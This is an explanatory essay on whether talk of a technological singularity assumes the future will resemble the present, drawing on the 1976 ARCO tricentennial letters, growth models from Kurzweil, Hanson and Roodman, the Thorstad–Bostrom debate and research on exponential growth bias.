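# Do discussions of the technological singularity assume that the future will resemble the present?

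## The charge, and the 1976 letters it rests on

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes so fast that human life changes beyond ordinary prediction. The word goes back to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. By Ulam's account, they discussed technical change that kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. According to Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019), the novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public with *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986 and explained it at more length in a 1993 essay.

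Popular accounts define the singularity more loosely. Forbes (2009), covering a Singularity Summit in New York, described it as the moment when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence". Not everyone who takes the idea seriously treats it as certain. In a talk for USENIX (2005), a computing association, Vinge presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, alongside another in which hardware progress levels off.

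Much of the current debate instead concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition covers the size of the change, but not how fast it comes or whether anyone could predict what follows.

People who discuss either idea are often accused of picturing today's world with better machines in it. A blunt early version of this complaint appears in *The False Expectation of a Gentle Upward Slope*, an October 2009 post on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy human life. The blogger writes that most people expect a future "much like the present, but with shinier toys", and that they distrust predictions of radical change while taking for granted the radical change they have already lived through.

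For evidence, the blogger quotes another writer who, while going through old science-fiction magazines, found a campaign in which the oil company Atlantic Richfield (ARCO) asked Americans to describe life in 2076, the country's tricentennial. About 60,000 replied. By this writer's summary, they foresaw a world "like 1976 in 2076, only more so". They gave no hint of the telecommunications revolution already under way, what Bill Gates and Steve Jobs were doing, or what might grow out of the Arpanet, a network that let computers at different sites exchange data and files. *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) reports that in 1968 the US Defense Department's research agency invited companies to bid for the work on that network. The accusation is that, on most public discussion boards, most people discussing a technological singularity "wear the same blinders"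 as the Americans of a third of a century before.

The people in blinders could be sceptics, who dismiss a singularity because they expect the gentle slope to continue, or believers, who accept that something enormous is coming but imagine it with the jobs, families and governments of their own day. The blogger seems to mean the sceptics, since the post later complains about people who expect life expectancy to rise as slowly as it always has. But the complaint people now make about AI forecasts applies to both groups, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

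It is unclear who wrote the quoted passage. The post gives no name, and neither does Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, October 19 2009* (2009), which reprints most of the passage without the sentence about blinders. Searches for the wording lead only back to the blog. The phrase about a third of a century dates the passage to roughly 2009, so it was probably new when the blogger quoted it. Its writer relied on an unnamed magazine reviewer, who had said that most of the visions would have struck science-fiction fans of the 1970s as 20 or 30 years out of date. That reviewer may be Thomas Easton (1983), whose *Review of the nonfiction work "The Tricentennial Report"* is listed in an online bibliography, but the listing does not give the magazine, so this is a guess. Nothing in the passage suggests that its writer had read the letters, so they are worth going back to.

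### What ARCO asked for

The advertisement ran in the *Oakland Tribune* on 16 June 1976, according to Paleo-Future (2008), a blog that collects old visions of the future. Gizmodo's *Tricentennial Report Ad (Oakland Tribune, 1976)* reproduces the full text, which is an odd way to measure expectations. ARCO asked people about "the changes you would like to see take place in America", not what they thought would happen, and promised to put the results before people in a position to act on them. This invited readers to petition, and many did. One correspondent wanted a constitutional convention within ten years, and another wanted free postage for anyone writing to Congress. Neither letter is much evidence of what its author expected of 2076.

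The advertisement also supplied topics, including energy problems and increased or reduced regulation of business. Other questions were whether people would choose a spouse by computer, whether machines should replace teachers, and whether Americans should live underground or in plastic bubbles. So when the replies focus on energy and government, that partly reflects the advertisement's questions.

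Atlantic Richfield Company's *The tricentennial report* (1977), subtitled *Letters from America*, was 80 pages long. Gizmodo's *The Tricentennial Report* describes how it also included children's drawings, speculative fiction and interviews with professionals and philosophers. Even at ten letters a page, the booklet could have printed only 800 of them, or about one in 75. ARCO's editors chose which letters to print, and journalists and bloggers have since picked out the ones they found funniest or most striking. The drawings are an even narrower sample, since those in Smithsonian Magazine's *1970s Children Draw Robot Presidents and Nuclear Apocalypse* come mainly from one teacher's classes at a New York high school.

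The surviving excerpts therefore can't show what proportion of the letters expressed a given view. Flashbak's *Letters From The Tricentennial* asserts that most of the ARCO letters forecast doom, but gives no count. The letters can still refute a claim that some idea was absent, since one counterexample is enough.

### The letters against the summary

The letters in Mental Floss' *11 Areas of Future Life Covered in The Tricentennial Report* don't all support the first claim, that people foresaw 1976 "only more so". In one, a high-school student has Americans taking barbecued-chicken pills to the Fourth of July picnic and keeping livestock only as pets. A Houston man thinks he can "safely say" that reliable star travel will exist within a century, even if nothing ever beats the speed of light. Another writer imagines a string of space colonies, each housing tens of thousands of people, that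 beam solar energy to Earth. In a short story by a man from Pleasantville, New York, a week of scientific warfare nearly destroys mainland Asia, large parts of Europe, Africa and the United States. Ralph Doty of Cambridge, Massachusetts, expects a 2076 with hardly any gadgets, in which most people scrape a living from the soil, so that fatness becomes a mark of beauty and matchmakers go from town to town with photographs of obese brides.

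These visions go beyond exaggerating life in 1976. The anonymous writer seems to have confused two complaints, that the visions were stale and that they were timid. The reviewer made only the first, which looks fair, since food pills and voyages to the stars were already familiar from science fiction. But a thirty-year-old idea can still describe a world completely unlike the present.

The claim about computers is a little better supported, though not as worded. Dan Marvin of Sunnyvale, California, expected Congress to become "more computer oriented", because without computers it was too slow to hold its own against the President. Rowland Rugeley, writing from Texas, wanted to abolish the Electoral College and use computers and Social Security numbers to let individual citizens elect the president directly. Both letters are in Gizmodo's *Grumpy Americans of the 1970s Wanted to Rewrite the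 Constitution* (2015). One of the New York high-school students drew a robot running for president. The advertisement itself included computer matchmaking and teaching machines, so everyone who read it had already seen some hint of computing.

The anonymous writer had noticed a real but narrower omission in the excerpts, where nobody owns a computer, carries one around, or meets a stranger through one. The computers belong to institutions and do jobs those institutions already have. Congress uses them to legislate faster, and the country uses them to elect a president more directly.

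People in 1976 could have foreseen it, because some already had. In *The Computer in Your Future*, published by the research institute RAND, Ware (1967) forecast small, cheap, powerful computers, as readily available as telephone service, and suggested that one broadband cable might bring voice, video, a newspaper and computing into each home. Ten-year-old Marty Bohen foresaw part of it too, predicting "a pocket computer that has everything you can name" in a separate batch of 1970s letters about the year 2000, reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Great Depression and Ladies on the Moon*. Bohen's letter also predicted that all buildings would be round and all workers would be robots, which suggests how hard it was to tell the good guess from the bad ones.

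### What the writers did carry forward

Many of the letter writers projected their worries a century ahead, even if they did not project their living conditions. Mental Floss, drawing on the booklet, reports that energy drew more replies than any other subject. Americans were then living with the aftermath of the 1973 oil embargo, and many correspondents wanted a switch to solar power. Others suggested rationing. Richard Kleinbaum of New York proposed giving each family an annual energy allowance at a fixed price and making anything beyond it extremely expensive.

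The Watergate scandal had forced Richard Nixon from the presidency two years before, and its influence shows throughout the political letters. One writer wanted to make candidates disclose their education, political ties and past work. Another designed a training course for politicians, to be followed by five years of required government service. A third proposed an elected fourth branch of government with control over the FBI and the CIA. Fear of crowding led to proposals for a city capped at a million inhabitants and for what amounted to a single building housing eight million people, so that the land around it could return to nature and farming. A fourth-grader predicted that many people would keep small farms in 2076 because of food shortages.

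Even the one outright utopia consists of solutions to 1970s problems. Jane Petti of Brooklyn foresaw clear air and a humanity that had mastered disease, population growth and its own hostilities.

On 4 July 1976 the *Grand Prairie Daily News* collected an unrelated set of letters, which Flashbak prints alongside the ARCO material. The writers, some of them high-school students, had much the same concerns. They expected overpopulation, hunger in Asia and Europe, push-button war and perhaps no world at all. There are only a handful of these letters, but ARCO's prompts cannot explain the concerns in them.

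In one ARCO letter, Sheri Lynn Brown, a student from Sylmar, California, used the recent past to predict a very different future. She reasoned that because customs had changed a great deal over 20 years, there would be no marriage in 100 years and families would matter less. Her argument is close to extrapolation, which strictly means predicting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. Brown had no numbers, but she likewise assumed that the changes of the 1960s and 1970s would continue. She expected the future to resemble the present in how customs were changing, but not in the customs themselves.

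The blogger does something similar. The 2009 newsletter forecasts that the 2040s will differ from 2009 as profoundly as 2009 differed from the 1970s. This is a radical prediction about daily life but a conservative one about the pace of change, which it expects to stay about the same, so it is not a forecast of a singularity.

### Three questions inside one accusation

The charge is weakest where it moves from the letters to the discussion boards, because the anonymous writer didn't count or quote any discussions or name any board. The comparison is also uneven, since ARCO heard from whoever answered an advertisement, while people who argued online about a singularity in 2009 presumably had more in common with the science-fiction fans whom the reviewer presented as better informed.

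The few numbers from the period don't help much either. In a September 2009 reader poll on a futurist site, only 6% of respondents endorsed the statement that a singularity was certain before the middle of the century. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reports the figure but warns that the poll did not properly measure agreement. Also, a person can decline to call a singularity certain and still expect the world to change beyond recognition.

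The word "blinders" covers three questions, and they need different evidence.

A continuity assumption is the assumption, stated or not, that some feature of the present will persist in the future someone is forecasting. Whether people who discuss a singularity or transformative AI make such assumptions, and about which features, is a factual question. Answering it requires examining their forecasts, and perhaps the psychology of how people imagine the future.

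It is not obvious that expecting the future to resemble the present is a mistake, though the anonymous writer treats it as obvious. Nobody can judge the letters' predictions about 2076 yet, but so far bold predictions have not always done better. Americans still marry and eat chicken. College Towns' *Bicentennial on Semiquincentennial* quotes some experts who in 1976 expected the end of suburbia, and so far anyone who simply assumed that the suburbs would remain has been more accurate.

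*Can anyone do better?* Recognizing the Arpanet's importance was harder in 1976 than it is in hindsight, because people would have had to pick it out from among the jetpacks, food pills and starships, and to know which parts of ordinary life it would leave unchanged. Some people, called superforecasters, have a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, but they earned it on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. Nobody has yet scored a forecast made before a singularity about what life would be like after it.

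## What a forecast can hold constant: levels, growth rates or feedback

The people who wrote to ARCO in 1976 and the blogger of 2009 all extrapolated from their own day, but their forecasts have little in common because they extrapolated different things. Many of the letter writers assumed that their worries would persist, while the blogger assumed that the pace of change would stay the same. Someone else could have assumed that change would keep accelerating and predicted far more of it than the blogger did.

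### Four kinds of continuity

Let x be the quantity being forecast, such as world output, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it changes. The simplest forecast holds the level constant, so dx/dt = 0 and x stays at its present value, x0. A forecast can instead hold the yearly gain constant at c, so dx/dt = c and x follows a straight line, reaching x0 + c·t after t years. If the forecast holds the percentage growth rate g constant, then dx/dt = g·x. Each year's gain is larger than the last because x is larger, and the path is exponential, x = x0·e^(g·t).

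A forecaster can also hold constant the feedback by which growth speeds itself up. Then even the percentage growth rate rises as x grows, and only the rule connecting the two stays fixed:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with a and b greater than zero

Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate is a·x^b. With b = 1, a quantity that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The solution is

x = (x0^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

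and the expression in brackets falls to zero at time t = 1/(a·b·x0^b). At that moment x becomes infinite. Growth of this kind usually goes by the name "hyperbolic". An exponential gets enormous but has a finite value on every date, so only the feedback case has a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off towards infinity.

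The same equation gives constant percentage growth when b = 0 and a constant yearly gain when b = −1. Much of the disagreement about a singularity is over whether b is above zero and, if so, for how long.

Take a quantity that stands at 100 and is growing by 10 a year.

| Held constant | A year ago | In 5 years | In 9 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly gain of 10 | 90 | 150 | 190 | 400 |
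| Growth of 10% a year | 90.9 | 161 | 236 | about 1,745 |
| Feedback, with a = 0.001 and b = 1 | 90.9 | 200 | 1,000 | infinite after 10 years |

In the feedback case, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only ten years in total.

The three growing cases barely differ over the latest year. A year ago the quantity would have been 90 or 90.9, a difference smaller than the error in most economic statistics. Ten years ago it would have been 0, 39 or 50, so older data distinguish the cases better. Finding out which rule the world economy has followed therefore requires data from long ago, when records were much worse. Even perfect records would show only which rule held in the past.

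### Kurzweil's linear and exponential views

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of the future with a "historical exponential view". He complained in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that people readily agree that technical change is accelerating, but then assume that the next 50 years will bring 50 years' worth of progress at today's rate. When someone tells him that self-replicating nanomachines are a hundred years away, he agrees if they mean a hundred years at today's rate of progress, but he expects that much progress to take only 25 years.

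Kurzweil's version of the accusation about blinders is that people hold the yearly gain constant when they should hold the growth rate constant. His argument requires both that people expect linear growth and that history has been exponential. Psychologists have run experiments on how people misjudge exponential growth, but these bear only on the first claim.

Kurzweil's historical claim becomes less clear when he puts numbers on it. According to the summary of his public talk *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000. He can't have meant quite that, because if the rate had doubled every decade throughout the past, the next ten years alone would match all earlier progress. The figure makes rough sense only as 10,000 years of progress at today's rate, and even then a smooth doubling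 gives about 7,400. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because nobody has a unit for "progress".

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" as a series of S-curves. Each technology grows fast and then levels off, but a new one takes over with a steeper curve, and together the curves add up to steady exponential growth. Kurzweil therefore holds constant the pattern of new technologies replacing old ones, rather than the growth rate of any single technology.

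Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, is that people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. That is about thirty doublings, a large but finite increase. Critics sometimes attack a different version. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess works through a pattern in which each doubling comes sooner than the last, and finds that after about 27 years a doubling takes roughly eight hours and brings as much change as the whole twentieth century. Bess calls this palpably absurd. The calculation is a fair objection to a forecast that holds the feedback constant, but not to one that holds only the growth rate constant, and Kurzweil's readers can't always tell which he is doing.

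### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, takes the long historical view needed for the worked example. It uses estimates of world product going back to two million years BC. For most of that span, the estimates are based on population figures and assume that people lived near subsistence, so the early numbers are very rough.

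Hanson found that three exponential eras, joined by a formula that lets each changeover be sudden or gradual, fit the series with an average error of 1.7%. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era. The fitted doubling time for the industrial era is 6.3 years, but the actual doubling time when he wrote was about 15 years. In the model, the difference arises because the economy was still in the middle of a slow changeover from farming to industry. A single hyperbola fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and went to infinity in 2004. Some of the better fit comes from Hanson's model having eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

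Hanson holds the percentage growth rate constant within each era. To forecast beyond the present era, he assumes that the jump in growth rate from one era to the next stays the same size. Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 250 and industry by about 145. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two and a half weeks. An alternative version of the model, which splits the industrial transition in two, gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

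The date is even less reliable. If the economy grew as much in the industrial era as it did in the hunting or farming era, Hanson's preferred model would put the next jump in 1976 or 1996. He got a date of 2072 by comparing the industrial era with the growth of animal brains before humans, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. That is a strange comparison for an economy. To his credit, he also tested the method on data that stopped in 1900. His alternative model forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late.

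Hanson's confidence varies between versions of his forecast. In the 2000 text, he finds it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change is likely within a century, but in the abstract of another version he writes that the record "weakly suggests" one might come. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* has him expecting a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson called that a bit too bold, since his draft had said only that such a break may follow. The passage of the magazine article reproduced by Econlib (2008) also has an arithmetical problem. It predicts a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, from doubling in 15 years to doubling in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has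 not yet reached.

### Roodman's accelerating economy

Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* observes that the same record of much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), develops the continuous-acceleration explanation.

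Roodman's series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He fitted the feedback equation to this series and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, which differ in each simulated history. Starting from 2019, the median simulated economy becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that the economy never becomes infinite is one in 10^69. Roodman rightly doesn't believe this probability, which holds only if the equation is right, and he tested the equation.

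Roodman fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. Output has been lower than forecast at every date since 1990, and the shortfall is now considerable. His trend line, which runs to 2047, reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about sixty times that in 2046, which implies a b of roughly 0.56 and growth of more than 8% a year in 2026. SUFE's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026), an outlook a Shanghai university circulated in January, put world growth at 2.7% for 2025 and roughly the same through 2027.

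This counts against Roodman's version of history more than Hanson's. If growth accelerates continuously, the growth rate should be visibly rising by now, whereas Hanson's separate eras allow a century of steady growth followed by a jump. That flexibility also makes Hanson's version harder to refute, which is a weakness.

In a famous 1960 example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a feedback equation to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that they chose the date with tongue in cheek. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote, so the equation stopped matching world population long before 2026.

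Roodman's model includes a causal mechanism, which von Foerster's curve lacked. Two people can't use the same plough at once, but any number can use the same idea, so an invention raises output everywhere at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investing some of that output doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, each of the four grows from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

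The feedback loop has to include people, and recent history doesn't fit that part of it. Roodman points out that for most of history extra output led to extra population, but in the last century or so families have become smaller as they became richer. An AI that could do a worker's job might restore this feedback, because a richer economy can always build more computers. Until that happens, fitting the equation to twelve thousand years of data and projecting it forward from 2019 assumes a mechanism that has partly stopped operating.

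Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out beyond a certain point. For instance, inventions take time to spread, and any delay makes the predicted output very large but finite. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than steady growth makes it look, and could explode or collapse. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) keeps the median of 2047 but presents it as an "outside view", a forecast from the historical record alone, to set against the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% or less.

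### The counter-charge

Believers in a singularity project the present forward just as sceptics do, but they pick a more exciting feature of it. Fisher and Severini trace this habit to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. By 1909 he was predicting that technical progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

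The most thorough version of the complaint is in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024). He disputes the claim that machines able to improve themselves will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence and cause a sharp break in human history. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could match human intelligence, but he objects to the further assumption that their intelligence would then multiply many times over. He thinks nobody has given enough evidence for that growth, though he does not rule it out.

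Thorstad's discussion of Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, shows how much a forecast depends on b. Bostrom assumes that machine intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, because the machines do the designing, then constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence produces the same gain each year. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which produces the b = 1 equation of the worked example. In his version, intelligence goes to infinity after a year and a half.

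Bostrom suggests that improving an AI system may become easier as the system grows more intelligent. He appeals to something like Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, and supposes that a roughly constant research effort produced it. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

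This is one instance of Thorstad's broader argument that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug company research produced more than forty approved medicines in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler is left with the harder ones.

Growth can still accelerate when research productivity falls, because a self-improving system also supplies more research. Suppose the growth rate that a given research effort can produce shrinks as x^(−c), where c measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed team of human researchers, b equals −c and growth slows. If research effort grows in proportion to x, then b equals 1 − c, and growth accelerates as long as c is less than one. In Thorstad's own figures for chips, the number of transistors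 rose about three-million-fold over 43 years while the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, which makes c about 0.2. So if three million times as many transistors could supply at least 18 times as much useful research, growth would not slow, provided that nothing other than research limited it.

Thorstad reasonably doubts both conditions. He argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This is probably his best argument, though the evidence from games is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400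 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, and it isn't obvious which of the two better measures intelligence.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster. Physical limits would also slow progress, since transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom and plants to make them cost billions. A tenfold speed-up in research would matter a great deal, but it would not be a singularity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* answers by distinguishing three feedback loops: AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or build more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays and the factory loop the longest. If software alone did not produce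 an intelligence explosion, all three loops together still might. This is a reasonable answer about how an explosion could happen, but it concedes that the explosion would be slower.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary the claim is depends on what one already expected to continue. Another great acceleration would be astonishing compared with the last hundred years, when growth in rich countries was fairly steady, but less so compared with the last twelve thousand, when growth sped up repeatedly. This longer record supports Roodman and Hanson more than Bostrom, because it covers economic output, and there is no long record of machines improving themselves.

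Some sceptics think the equations are too delicate to trust. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the models' results depend on whether one number is slightly below a threshold, in which case diminishing returns slow growth, or slightly above it, in which case output goes to infinity. This is true, but steady exponential growth is the most delicate case, because it needs b to be exactly zero. Economists traditionally avoided this problem by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. As Roodman observes, that builds the comfortable answer, steady growth, into the assumptions.

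### A dispute about history

The political scientists Fisher and Severini conclude that the two sides disagree less about AI than about the history of technology. Each side needs answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what time span it makes sense to forecast, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini think none of these answers can be proved scientifically.

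The same problems affect sceptics' forecasts. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only about how long the curve takes to level off. But Modis extrapolates too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%. An S-curve forecast holds the ceiling constant, and early data are a poor guide to where that ceiling is. In the worked example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 would have stood at 90.4 a year ago, close to the other growing cases, and would reach about 757 after 30 years.

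The diagnosis fits Kurzweil and Modis very well. Fisher and Severini add that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must show that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This addition fits less well, because some arguments for a singularity use neither premise.

### Trends and causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI writer who believes in an intelligence explosion, sorted arguments about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

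The *accelerating change* school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps develop more technology. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. This claim depends on the trend lasting, so nearly everything Thorstad and Modis say about flattening curves applies to it.

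The *event horizon* school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vernor Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what comes after such minds, because knowing what they would do requires being as smart as they are. This argument doesn't assume any growth curve, so it would still apply if progress had been slow and irregular for centuries, as long as such a mind eventually arrived.

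The *intelligence explosion* school rests on a causal mechanism. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to 0.9 of another, a single one would yield ten in all before the process died out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round would be over a hundred times the size of the first. Historical curves cannot be used to determine whether AI will fall above or below one, because until recently human brains did all the designing.

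Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the event horizon claim, because the prediction requires guessing what a superhuman mind would do. They also contradict the intelligence explosion claim, because the machines would by then be setting a faster pace. Both claims therefore support the accusation that this person is extrapolating wrongly. The accusation applies to someone who believes in an intelligence explosion only if they also name a date, which they usually do by extending a trend in computing power up to the point where AI begins to improve itself.

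The economic arguments divide in a similar way. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* distinguishes two arguments about feedback from an argument from ignorance. In the feedback arguments, AI replaces human labour and output pays for more AI. The argument from ignorance is that growth has risen a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, and might do so again. It relies on history but not on a particular curve, and it can support some probability of a great acceleration but not a date.

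A forecast based on a mechanism still needs numbers. Whether the feedback loop in AI research would accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research a better machine can do, and forecasters usually estimate both from the record of human research on earlier computers. Yudkowsky later wrote a long study of these questions, in which he still classed the economics of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

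## Why people may carry the present forward: the psychological evidence

Kurzweil's complaint that people take a linear view of the future is partly a claim about psychology. Thirty years before he published *The Singularity Is Near*, psychologists were testing a similar claim, and they found that people are bad at continuing exponential curves. Of the several explanations for why someone might picture a future too much like the present, this one has the best support. In the main experiments, researchers asked about pollution, savings, infections and personality, not AI.

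### Exponential growth bias

People show exponential growth bias when they treat steady percentage growth as though the amount added each year were more constant than it is. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe it as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions when judging them intuitively.

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes a classic experiment from 1975. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked participants to estimate, without calculating, what the index would be five years later if nobody acted to reduce the pollution. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In some versions of the task, 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct figure and two-thirds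 guessed less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they saw a curve or made a separate forecast for each year.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, express the error as a formula. When a quantity multiplies by e^b each year, people extrapolate as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth rate they take in, and α is a rough correction that varies from person to person. For most participants in 1975, β was about 0.2 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. Someone with a β of 0.2 who made no correction (α = 1) would put the pollution index at about 400. Adding the last year's gain of 93 five more times gives 613, so people's estimates can be even lower than a linear extrapolation.

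Hanjo Hamann has objected that the numbers did not follow an exact exponential function, and that pollution need not grow exponentially. Teichman and Zamir reply that the many later studies survive this criticism. Those studies probably do, but Hamann's point about pollution matters for AI. A participant who guessed 1,000 because they expected pollution to level off had not misunderstood anything.

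Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, avoided that problem by telling people the interest rate. They put ten questions to 569 members of a representative US panel, paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer, and let people work at home with any tools they liked. One question in effect asked what $100 becomes after 20 periods at 10%. The correct answer is $673, but someone who ignores compounding gets $300. They estimated that about a third of participants ignored compounding completely and 96% underestimated it to some degree. Their model implies that the median participant would have answered about $400. Age, education and an interactive graph made no difference.

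The bias also seems to matter outside experiments. Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrow more and save less. Levy and Tasoff found that people with fully accurate perceptions had 55–90% more in assets than fully biased people with similar incomes and education. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the bias caused the difference.

### Whether instruction helps

In late March 2020, when coronavirus cases were growing exponentially, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. An expectation that the virus would slow down can't explain these errors,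 because the days had already passed. However, some participants may not have followed the figures.

In a second study, the researchers told half the participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume linear growth. This three-sentence instruction partly corrected the error. In a third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Those who forecast in five three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who answered in one step. Both methods also raised support for social distancing.

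Wording also matters. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) gave some people a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. They asked about a disease growing at 9% a day, about one growing at 26% a day, and about how many cases people would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9%.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
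|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Using doubling times reduced the bias a great deal, but when growth was fast, 67% of people were still biased, down from 90%. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly been less successful. Teichman and Zamir report that raising the reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect in one study, and that advanced economics students still made the error, though to a lesser degree than others.

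If the bias applies to AI, someone could accept that computing power will keep growing at its present percentage rate and still greatly underestimate how much there will be in ten years. Writers on AI often assume that it does apply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) states that humans have a bias toward linear extrapolation, citing well-known authors, but does not test this on anyone's forecast of AI.

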